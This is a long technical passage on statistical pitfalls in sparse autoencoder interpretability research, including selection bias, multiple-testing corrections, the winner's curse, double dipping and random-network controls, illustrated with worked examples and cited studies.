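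Different models approximate different annotators better, but they may have learned to make the same mistakes. Paulo and Belrose's results are weaker evidence of this than they first appear. On 56 features, the intruder scores of four strong models mostly correlated at 0.85 to 0.90 with each other and at 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores. Most of this gap disappears after allowing for luck, which affects the human scores more because they came from 10 to 20 rounds per feature and the models' from 100. Under the same assumptions as before, luck alone would limit the correlation to about 0.91 between a person's scores from 15 rounds and a model's scores, and to about 0.97 between two models' scores.

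Prediction tasks offer a more direct check because researchers can see which answers are wrong. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, they share most of their errors. A majority vote of three judges who are each right 90% of the time will be right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

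## How picking a few features distorts a conclusion

Researchers choose which features to study in several ways, and each makes a different claim unreliable:

| How researchers chose the features | What becomes unreliable |
|---|---|
| Browsing dashboards until some look clear | The share of the dictionary that is clear |
| Searching the labels for a topic | How many features concern the topic, and whether any do |
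| Ranking by a score and taking the top few | How high the true scores are, and what the features do |
| Keeping features whose intervention worked | How large the effects are, and how often such interventions work |
| Testing features on the data used to choose them | The test result |

### Some features or most features

Suppose 5% of the 16,384 features in a dictionary are clear. That is about 819 features, enough to fill any paper with good examples. Someone opening dashboards at random would find a clear feature about once every 20 tries, so collecting ten at a minute per dashboard would take a little over three hours. If 95% of the features were clear, it would take about 11 minutes. The published examples could look equally good in both cases.

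A random sample of ten features would distinguish these dictionaries. The chance that all ten are clear is about 60% for the good dictionary and one in ten trillion for the poor one. A claim about most features needs a random sample, because ten hand-picked examples can only show that some features are clear.

Bricken and colleagues address these claims in separate parts of their paper. Their detailed case studies, which they describe as an existence proof, cover four features that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters). In "Global Analysis", they examine how interpretable the typical feature is and report the blinded ratings described earlier. That analysis still excludes the 460 of 4,096 features that were dead or almost never active.

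Hand-picked examples are appropriate evidence for a claim that something exists. One good counterexample, however researchers found it, refutes the claim that sparse autoencoders can't find anything more specific than a neuron. Random sampling is also very unlikely to find a particular rare feature. A random sample of 100 live features from Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would have about one chance in 120,000 of including the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

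Choosing easy features also made stricter tests possible. Bricken and colleagues wrote a program to recognise Arabic script and compared its output with the feature's activation on 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74. They also found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random start, and showed that switching off the original feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They say it would be hard to write such a program for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games. Even for the four chosen features, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to about 0.8. Bricken and colleagues attribute the lowest, for base64, mostly to a program that was too broad.

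An existence claim can still fail if the evidence for each example is weak. Suppose the top five texts for a meaningless feature have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a theme by accident. A dictionary of 16,384 such features would contain about 16 that seemed to have a clear meaning. This objection doesn't apply to the Arabic script feature, because an accident could not produce such a close match over millions of tokens.

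### Searching by label and ranking by score

Templeton and colleagues usually found features of interest by giving the model a prompt on a topic, looking at which features were most active, and using automated labels to see what each one might mean. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for names of landmarks. Anyone who looked only at the top feature would miss that several features represent the phrase together.

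Searches that rely on labels can miss features whose labels are vague or wrong. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list them all. They counted a borough only if one of the five most active features had an automated explanation that specifically indicated that borough. The dictionary probably lacks features for some boroughs, but a poor explanation would also make a feature seem absent.

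Searches can also return many wrong features when the topic is rare. In another invented example, a dictionary of 16,384 features has ten that respond to deception, and eight of these have correct labels. If 0.2% of the other features have labels that wrongly mention deception, a search will return those eight features and about 33 mislabeled ones.

Ranking features by a score can favour unusual features for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by how often they activated selected ones that were always on, and the top token for every one was "the". The paper also describes a problem with scoring a feature by how much more common a token is when the feature is active than in the text overall. If the feature activates on every occurrence of a rare token, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number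 of times the feature activated. In 100,000 tokens, a feature that activates once, on a typing error found nowhere else, scores 100,000, while a feature that activates on all 50 occurrences of "watermelon" and nothing else scores 2,000.

A feature may also score highly because it responds to something real other than what the researchers were looking for. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the 100 highest-ranked "reasoning" features for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of them became significantly more active when the researchers inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. These figures include features that responded only weakly, but they show that the ranking often selected features that respond to particular words.

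Scores based on activation are especially poor evidence of how changing a feature will affect the model's output. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the first. Both correlate equally well with the output, yet switching off the second does nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts usually don't determine the effect of an intervention.

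Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They disclose that they selected this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required such a contrast. The example shows that the problem can occur, and the evidence that it is common comes from their tests on four models.

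In those tests, they predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases where there was any effect. Predictions from a regression on the features' activations were right in only 17–35%. The regression predicted the wrong direction less often than these figures suggest, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature inactive there.

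The best way to rank features depends on the claim the ranking is meant to support. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes between features that predict sentiment, features that can steer it, and features that the model uses to judge it. Evidence that a feature does one of these things does not establish that it does the others.

### Testing 32,000 features at once

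Researchers often look for features related to a task by testing each feature for an association with it. Suppose a dictionary has 32,000 features, none of them related to sentiment. If a researcher tests them all for an association with sentiment at the 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the cut-off becomes 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%. This is suitable when a single false claim would be a serious problem, but it misses many real associations.

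The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable rate $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The features with the $k$ smallest p-values then pass. Suppose that in another dictionary of 32,000 features, $q$ is 0.1 and the largest such $k$ is 200, with a p-value of 0.0006, just under the limit of $(200/32{,}000) \times 0.1 = 0.000625$. If no feature were related to the task, about $32{,}000 \times 0.0006$, or 19, would have p-values this small. Since 200 do, probably fewer than a tenth of them are false positives. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, and tests on overlapping features may not meet that requirement.

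Both corrections must count every feature that had a chance of being chosen. If a researcher ranks 32,000 unrelated features and tests only the top ten, those ten will have p-values of about 0.0003 or less. All ten would pass a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which has a cut-off of 0.005. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) cautiously corrects for the size of the full dictionary, even though it could test only a few features because most in its sparse autoencoders never activated on the simple test videos of a moving ball.

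*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how analysis without a correction can produce spurious correlations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis methods found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some patterns in its activations on 300 film-review sentences were "significantly" correlated with sentiment, though according to the paper these correlations would probably not survive either correction.

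Correcting for multiple tests removes only associations that arise by chance. A simple classifier trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment with some success, probably because even random weights preserve information about which words are in a sentence. That association is real, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

### Comparing each feature with an artificial copy

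Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method of limiting false discoveries, called Model-X knockoffs. It compares each feature with an artificial copy, its knockoff, which could not have any relationship with the task beyond what the real features already explain. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program creates a knockoff for each feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but the program never sees the task labels.
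2. A classifier learns to predict the task labels from the originals and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
3. Each feature gets a score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. The program chooses the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

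If a feature is irrelevant, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features, but the method needs more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q$ set to 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of the 512, or 25%. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative scores.

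The 25% applies only to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. This filter did not use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't create false positives, but it may have removed the features that would most interest an annotator. A feature that activates only on "dreadful" would have a low average activation because most sentences don't contain the word. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features activated on more than half of the inputs, so a narrow label such as "harsh criticism" is unlikely to fit them.

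Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious. The method doesn't support this conclusion, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so two features that respond to the same angry words could make each other look unnecessary.

The guarantee is also weaker than the paper suggests. It limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it doesn't ensure that at most 10% of these 129 are false. It also assumes that the features' distribution is known. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor match for activations that are never negative and often zero. The experiment covers one layer, one task and one random seed. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data, so it doesn't show how well the features would predict the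 sentiment of new sentences.

### Why top-rated features are worse than they look

Features with the highest ratings tend to be good ones that also got lucky ratings. When someone rates them again, the luck usually doesn't repeat, so their average rating falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, or the winner's curse when the chosen items are the best in a ranking.

Suppose each feature's rating is $x = t + e$, where $t$ is how clear the feature truly is and $e$ is annotator noise. In this invented example, $t$ has a mean $\mu$ of 50 and a standard deviation $\sigma_F$ of 10, and the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma_E$ of 10. The reliability is therefore

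$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2} = \frac{100}{100 + 100} = 0.5$$

To find the true clarity of features with a given rating, consider the quantity $t - \rho x$. Its covariance with the rating is

$$\sigma_F^2 - \rho\,(\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2) = 0$$

If $t$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, zero covariance means that $t - \rho x$ is independent of $x$. Choosing features by their ratings therefore leaves its average at $\mu - \rho\mu$, which gives the shrinkage formula:

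$$E[t \mid x] = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

With a reliability of 0.5, the true scores of the chosen features are, on average, half as far above the mean as their ratings. The ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1, and the top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen features therefore have an average rating of about 88 but an average true score of about 69.

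More noise makes this bias worse. For the top 1%, the average overstatement is $2.67\,\sigma_E^2/\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_E^2}$:

| Standard deviation of noise | Reliability | Average rating of the top 1% | True average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 77 | 77 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 88 | 69 | 19 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 98 | 65 | 33 |

As noise increases, the chosen features get higher ratings, but their true quality falls. Averaging ratings from four independent annotators would cut the noise from 10 to 5 and the overstatement from 19 points to 6. Readers should be especially sceptical of a paper's best examples if annotators disagree a lot.

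Real ratings may not follow a normal distribution. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, which concerns genetics, describes a more general correction called Tweedie's formula. For normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_E^2$, it is

$$E[t \mid x] = x + \sigma_E^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of observed ratings across all features. In the invented example, the added term is $-(x-50)/2$, which gives the same answer as before. Readers need ratings for a representative set of features to estimate $p(x)$, so they can't make this correction if a paper publishes ratings only for its best features.

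Strict significance tests can increase the overstatement, which *The projack* says can be extreme in genetics. Suppose a feature's true association with a task is four standard errors above zero. At the ordinary 5% level, it would nearly always pass, and the passing estimates would average 4.05 standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,000 tests, it would pass only about 21% of the time, and the passing estimates would average 5.4. The correction prevents false positives, but the associations that pass it look stronger than they are.

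Reporting only the interventions that appear to work can make a harmful change look helpful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a harmful change measured with noise as large as the harm. The same reasoning applies to features. Suppose that amplifying any feature in a group lowers a model's score by one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of the features will appear to help. A researcher who reports only these will claim an average gain of about half a point, even though amplifying each one lowers the score by a point.

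### Choosing and testing on the same data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers see no overall change in how a group of neurons responds after a treatment, so they split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active and the busy ones less active, but regression to the mean could produce this pattern even if the treatment did nothing.

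Double dipping can be hard for researchers to notice in their own work. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people alternating for months between looking at the data and running preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. Someone who browses dashboards, revises a label and then checks it against the same texts can easily lose track in the same way.

Testing labels on unseen texts avoids judging them on the texts used to write them, but researchers can still bias the result by using the test scores to choose which labels to report. Suppose each of 1,000 labels would predict activations correctly 70% of the time, and researchers test each on 20 unseen texts. About eight labels will get at least 19 right by luck. If the researchers publish only these, they will report accuracies of at least 95%, though the same labels would average 70% on another 20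 texts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the same point about ranking language models by score, which favours lucky results even when every test item is new.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing features on one part of the data and reporting results from another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" until it has passed tests on separate data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that splitting the data this way brought the bias close to zero, but left less data for each step. The benefit was greatest when the options were nearly tied, which is likely in dictionaries with many similar features. When one option was clearly best, the bias was already small, and splitting could make the estimate less accurate overall.

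New texts are not enough if the same annotator rates them and has a lasting preference for certain features. In the earlier model, the correlation was 0.70 between two sets of ratings from the same annotator and 0.60 between ratings from two different annotators. Suppose one annotator rates the chosen features 30 points above their own average. If that annotator rates them again later, the new ratings are expected to be $30 \times 0.70 = 21$ points above average. A new annotator's ratings are expected to be only $30 \times 0.60 = 18$ points above average, because they wouldn't share the first annotator's preferences.

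Researchers can also change which features they study after seeing a result. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The paper reports that a first comparison of stable and unstable features found no difference in how interpretable they were. The researchers then realised that they had compared features that activate often, almost none of which were clear, so they switched to a range of less active ones. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the new range after seeing the first result, so a positive result would need to be confirmed on features they had not yet examined.

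## Chosen features compared with random ones and with controls

### Hand-picked and random units in an image network

One way to measure the effect of hand-picking is to have the same people judge chosen units and random ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, did this with Inception V1, an image-recognition network. Their units were feature maps, each of which responds to one visual pattern anywhere in an image. They used 45:

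- Thirty-six were random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of the network's nine modules.
- Nine were hand-picked, one per module. Seven came from a published overview of particularly interpretable feature maps. The overview had none for the last two modules, so Borowski and colleagues picked those themselves.

Ten people familiar with this kind of network took the two-choice test described earlier, choosing which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. They judged every unit once with photographs as examples and once with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Overall, they were right 92% of the time with example photographs and 82% with synthetic images.

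Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant with photographs (p = 0.59) or with synthetic images (p = 0.18). It was significant when Borowski and colleagues combined the two conditions (p = 0.035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small.

The separate tests could easily have missed a real effect, because each participant judged only nine hand-picked units per condition. If random variation in individual answers were the only source of noise, the study would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points with photographs (e.g. 98% versus 91%) or 12 points with synthetic images (e.g. 92% versus 80%). It would usually have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points.

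The combined test had twice as many answers, but its estimate is still imprecise. Its F statistic of 6.14 gives a t of $\sqrt{6.14} = 2.48$, and the cut-off for ten participants is 2.26. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about a tenth of the estimated difference ($1 - 2.26/2.48$) to nearly twice that difference. This is weak evidence that hand-picking helped, and it doesn't establish by how much.

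Branch type also confounds the comparison. All nine hand-picked units came from pooling branches, but only nine of the random units did. Comparing the hand-picked units with only those nine random ones would separate the effect of hand-picking from the effect of the branch, though with even less data.

The result may not hold for dictionaries with many unclear features. Participants already did well on the random units, partly because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. Hand-picked units therefore could not score much higher.

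### Features ranked by their effect on a task

Researchers more often choose features that matter for a task than features that only look clear, and this can also make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes ratings of three groups of features from Pythia-70M: a random sample, the 30 with the largest effect on a grammar task, and the 30 with the largest effect on classifying people's professions. It also includes ratings of neurons chosen in the same three ways.

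| Mean interpretability rating (0 to 100) | Features | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 32.6 | 20.2 |
| Top 30 for the grammar task | 62.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| Top 30 for the profession task | 81.5 | 36.0 | 45.5 |

Features outperform neurons in every row, but their advantage is more than twice as large in the profession task as in the random sample. A study that rated only the profession features would describe those features accurately but overstate the advantage of the dictionary as a whole.

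The ranking used each feature's indirect effect, which is the change in the model's output when researchers replace the feature's activation on one text with its activation on another:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, $x_{\text{clean}}$ might be "The teacher" and $x_{\text{patch}}$ "The teachers". The measure $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −2.0 on "The teacher" and setting one feature to its value on "The teachers" raises $m$ to −0.5, that feature's indirect effect is 1.5. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the model's gradients.

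A feature that is inactive on both texts has an effect of zero, because replacing its activation changes nothing. The ranking therefore leaves out every feature that is inactive on the task's texts, including most rare ones, whereas uniform sampling gives rare features the same chance as common ones. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from how often features activate rather than from their effect on the task. A random sample matched to the chosen features by layer and activation frequency would separate these two explanations.

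The task also affects how easy the selected features are to label. The profession classifier was trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right by using gender alone. Many of the features in its circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to recognise on a dashboard. If the task depended on irony or legal reasoning, the selected features might be much harder to label.

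Causal importance alone doesn't explain the high ratings, because the neurons with the largest effects were hardly clearer than random ones. For the grammar task, their average rating was slightly lower than that of random neurons.

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety, from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. The researchers call them crowdworkers, but they were not typical ones. The raters often described features by subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". This may have lowered the ratings of the grammar features in particular, which could explain part of the gap between 62.3 and 81.5.

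The published averages have no standard errors. If each group had 30 features and the ratings within a group had a standard deviation of 25, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Chance would then be very unlikely to explain the profession features' 28.7-point lead over random ones, but it could explain the grammar features' 9.5-point lead.

### Auditing a classifier with 67 features

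The same profession classifier provides an example of an audit that relies on a few features from much larger dictionaries. The aim was to stop the classifier from using gender, without any training examples of female professors or male nurses. The researchers chose the features as follows:

1. For each biography in the training data, a program estimated how much the classifier's error would change if a feature's activation were set to zero. It measured error as the negative log of the probability given to the correct profession.
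2. The program added up the estimates for each feature over all the tokens in a biography, then averaged the totals over the biographies.
3. It kept the features whose average effect exceeded a threshold of 0.1 in either direction. There were 67, from dictionaries of 32,768 features each.
4. The researchers read a dashboard for every one of the 67 and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession. They switched those off.

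They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender.

The researchers also used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off instead. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, and agreement with gender was 54.3%. People reading dashboards did about as well as this method, which had access to the right answers.

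This small, unrepresentative set of features was suitable because the researchers made no claim about the rest of the dictionary. They also didn't rely on their labels being correct, since the classifier would probably have done badly on the balanced data if they had misread many of the dashboards.

The audit is much weaker evidence that no other features use gender. With the 55 features turned off, the classifier's accuracy was 76.0% for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy, compared with 91.9% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Training the first classifier further on the original biographies raised its figure to 89.0%. Some of the remaining gap may come from features below the threshold or from the part of the model's activity that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

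An auditor looking for deception in a language model would face a harder version of this problem. The auditor could establish that the model has a deception feature by finding one and showing its effect on the output. But failing to find one among the 67 most influential features would be weak evidence that the model has none, because the ranking covers only the texts the auditor supplied. If those texts were biographies, the ranking would miss a feature that matters only when the model negotiates a contract.

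### How a few examples persuade a reader

A published set of examples usually shows only the final version of each dashboard, not how many features the researchers rejected or how many ways they displayed a feature before a pattern appeared.

In the earlier example of 16,384 meaningless features, about 16 looked clear by accident to someone who read only their top texts. Researchers could also show more words around each activating token, show fewer texts, look at the promoted tokens, or ask a language model to suggest a theme. If reading the top texts and each of these four alternatives has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a convincing pattern for a feature, about 82 features will look clear in at least one of the five views.

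Researchers tend to read a longer context or excuse a mismatched text only when a feature looks unclear, and they stop as soon as it looks clear. This is a problem even though each step can be sensible, since some features do need a longer context and one mismatched text doesn't always refute a label. An impressive subject makes the problem worse, because a reader who sees a feature labelled "perseverance in the face of hardship" may remember the label and never check whether the texts support it. Calling the features "randomly selected" doesn't rule out bias if the researchers drew several random sets and published the best one.

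### Testing Anthropic's claims on another model

Critics can also choose examples. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined claims by Templeton and colleagues that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and that researchers can use these features to steer a model, by increasing or suppressing their activation while the model writes.

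They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they looked for comparable features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used a public set of 32 autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. The language model o4-mini had written the features' labels. The table shows some of the features they tested.

| Label | What activated the feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
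| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese | Increasing it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee |
| "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" | Words such as "grief" and "sorrow" | Increasing it turned cheerful openings into sad stories |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography | Suppressing it removed "exposure" from an answer about camera settings |
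| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" | Suppressing it made the model avoid "coffin" and use words such as "casket" |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | Text including "Racing Pigeon" | Increasing it made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird |

Ronge and colleagues tested the first feature on sentences they wrote at four levels of relevance to coffee. Its activation rose with each level, which was the main pattern Templeton and colleagues had reported for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for hypothetical statements and for lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

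Other features had misleading labels. One was labeled as being about climate change but activated on 96.67% of all tokens. That density, shown on its dashboard, was enough to rule out the label.

Differences between similar labels were also a poor guide to how the features differed. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well. Only two of the five sets had their strongest normalised effect on the intended feature. Matching sets to features at random would produce at least two such results about a quarter of the time.

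One possible defense of the original claims is that the models and dictionaries differed. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary was about 1,000 times the size of each Llama dictionary, and a larger dictionary might separate coffee shops from coffee beans more cleanly. Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn similar features, but even if that is true, a failure in a small dictionary needn't occur in a large one.

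A second reply is that some of these failures are the fault of the label rather than the feature. A feature that responds to the letters "coff" is easy to understand once someone has spotted the pattern, and steering it had the effect this pattern predicts. Kim and colleagues would put this case in their category for labels that miss a surface pattern. Ronge and colleagues accept that a bad label can be a cause, but object that features for strings of letters are not the human concepts that interpretability researchers had hoped to find.

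The steering results also depend on very little text. For each prompt and strength, Ronge and colleagues show one continuation of up to 70 tokens, with the random seed fixed. In one example, a small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a larger increase changed it to tennis. They treat the soccer answer as unexpected behaviour, but the model's output is partly random, so a small disturbance might have produced another common answer. Running each prompt with 100 different seeds would show whether the feature made soccer more likely.

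Finally, these examples are no more representative than the successful ones. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a few easily found failures are cause for concern if people want to rely on features for safety. This is a fair argument against trusting labels without checking them. For instance, someone who suppressed the feature labelled "references to coffee" to remove that topic would also have changed how the model wrote about funerals. But the examples do not show whether 2% or 60% of labels are this misleading. Testing a random sample of 100 of the roughly one million features in the 32 dictionaries would be enough to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points.

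### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even a random sample of features can mislead if almost any network would produce features that look equally clear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

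- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained input and output vectors for each token left in place;
- the trained model with a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "river" had nothing in common.

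They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B labeled each feature and was then given the fuzzing test described earlier. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the version with inconsistent token vectors scored near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

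A random network can produce clear features because text has structure. Each token enters the network as the same vector every time, and the random weights transform it in the same way. If "river" appears in only a few texts, an autoencoder can use one feature for it, and a language model can easily label that feature correctly, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the networks that the scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

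$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as it would if later features were more abstract. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not show this increase.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A feature that responds to eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one that responds to eight names for the same river. Still, the result suggests that features can be very different even when their average scores are similar.

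### Random directions in a trained network

Another control keeps the language model unchanged and replaces the autoencoder's learned directions with random ones. In a 2026 comparison that did this, the automated interpretability score was 0.87 for the random-direction baseline and 0.90 for trained autoencoders. If guessing would score 0.5, the correction used earlier gives 74% and 80%, which is still a small difference.

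Unlike a control that uses a random network, this one takes its activations from a trained model, so even random directions can pick up things the model has learned. The close scores raise doubts about how much the autoencoder's training contributed to interpretability, but they don't suggest that the language model learned nothing.

### What the controls imply for a handful of clear features

Both controls used automated scores, so they do not show that people would find the features equally clear. People might notice that one dictionary has mostly single-word features while another has features for ideas. But a rater who is only asked whether a feature is interpretable, Yes or No, would probably say Yes to "the word 'river'" in either dictionary. Human ratings of this kind may therefore have the same weakness. Showing people features from trained and random networks without telling them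 which is which would test this.

Suppose that blinded raters called 80% of features clear in a trained network and 70% in a random one. Five randomly sampled features would be $(0.8/0.7)^5$, or about 1.9, times as likely to all be clear if they came from the trained network. This would be only slight evidence that the features reflect learning. Five clear features chosen by hand would be no evidence, because a researcher could find thousands of them in either network's dictionary.

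The control results are compatible with the labels being correct. If a feature in a random network activates on "river" and nowhere else, "the word 'river'" is a correct label and should score highly. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. But the high score isn't evidence that the network had learned a concept.

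Some well-known features have passed tests that a random network would be expected to fail, so the controls do not undermine all of them. The coffee feature in Llama responds to coffee words in German and Japanese as well as English. A network that assigns every token a random vector would not group those words together. Switching off the Arabic script feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, an ability that a random network does not have.

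These tests are most informative when researchers also apply them to the controls. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen features from a trained network each respond to the same idea in several languages, and none of 100 from a network with random weights do, the difference is good evidence of learning. Without the second figure, readers would have to assume that a network with random weights could not have produced the same result.

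## Rules for which features enter and leave a study

A comparison between a trained network and a random one is fair only if researchers choose features from both by the same rules. If they write those rules down, another team can select the same features, and readers can see which features the study excluded.

### The dictionary and the sampling frame

The first rule is to identify the dictionary exactly. "The autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2" is too vague, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders for that layer with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. A complete name gives the language model, the layer and the place within it, the type of autoencoder, its width (the number of features), the training data, the training seed and the version of the weights. A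 checksum, a short code computed from the file, lets readers confirm they have the same weights.

Researchers next set the sampling frame, the explicit list of features they will sample from. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, the frame starts as the index numbers 0 to 16,383, and each exclusion shortens it. The frame limits the study's conclusions, because even a perfect random sample from a frame of 5,000 features provides no direct evidence about the other 11,384.

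### What common exclusions remove

| Researchers exclude | What leaves the study | What the results then describe |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | Units that never activated on a stated amount of text | Live features, not the whole dictionary |
| Very rare features | Features with too few activating texts to fill a dashboard | Features that activate fairly often |
| Very frequent features | Units active on a large share of all tokens | More selective features, which may produce only part of the total activation |
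| Near-duplicates | All but one of a group of features with similar directions | Distinct directions, not typical features |
| Features with low automated scores | Features that a language model could not describe well | Features that have already passed a test of interpretability |
| "Uninterpretable" features | The annotators' negative answers | Features that annotators could label, but not how common these are |

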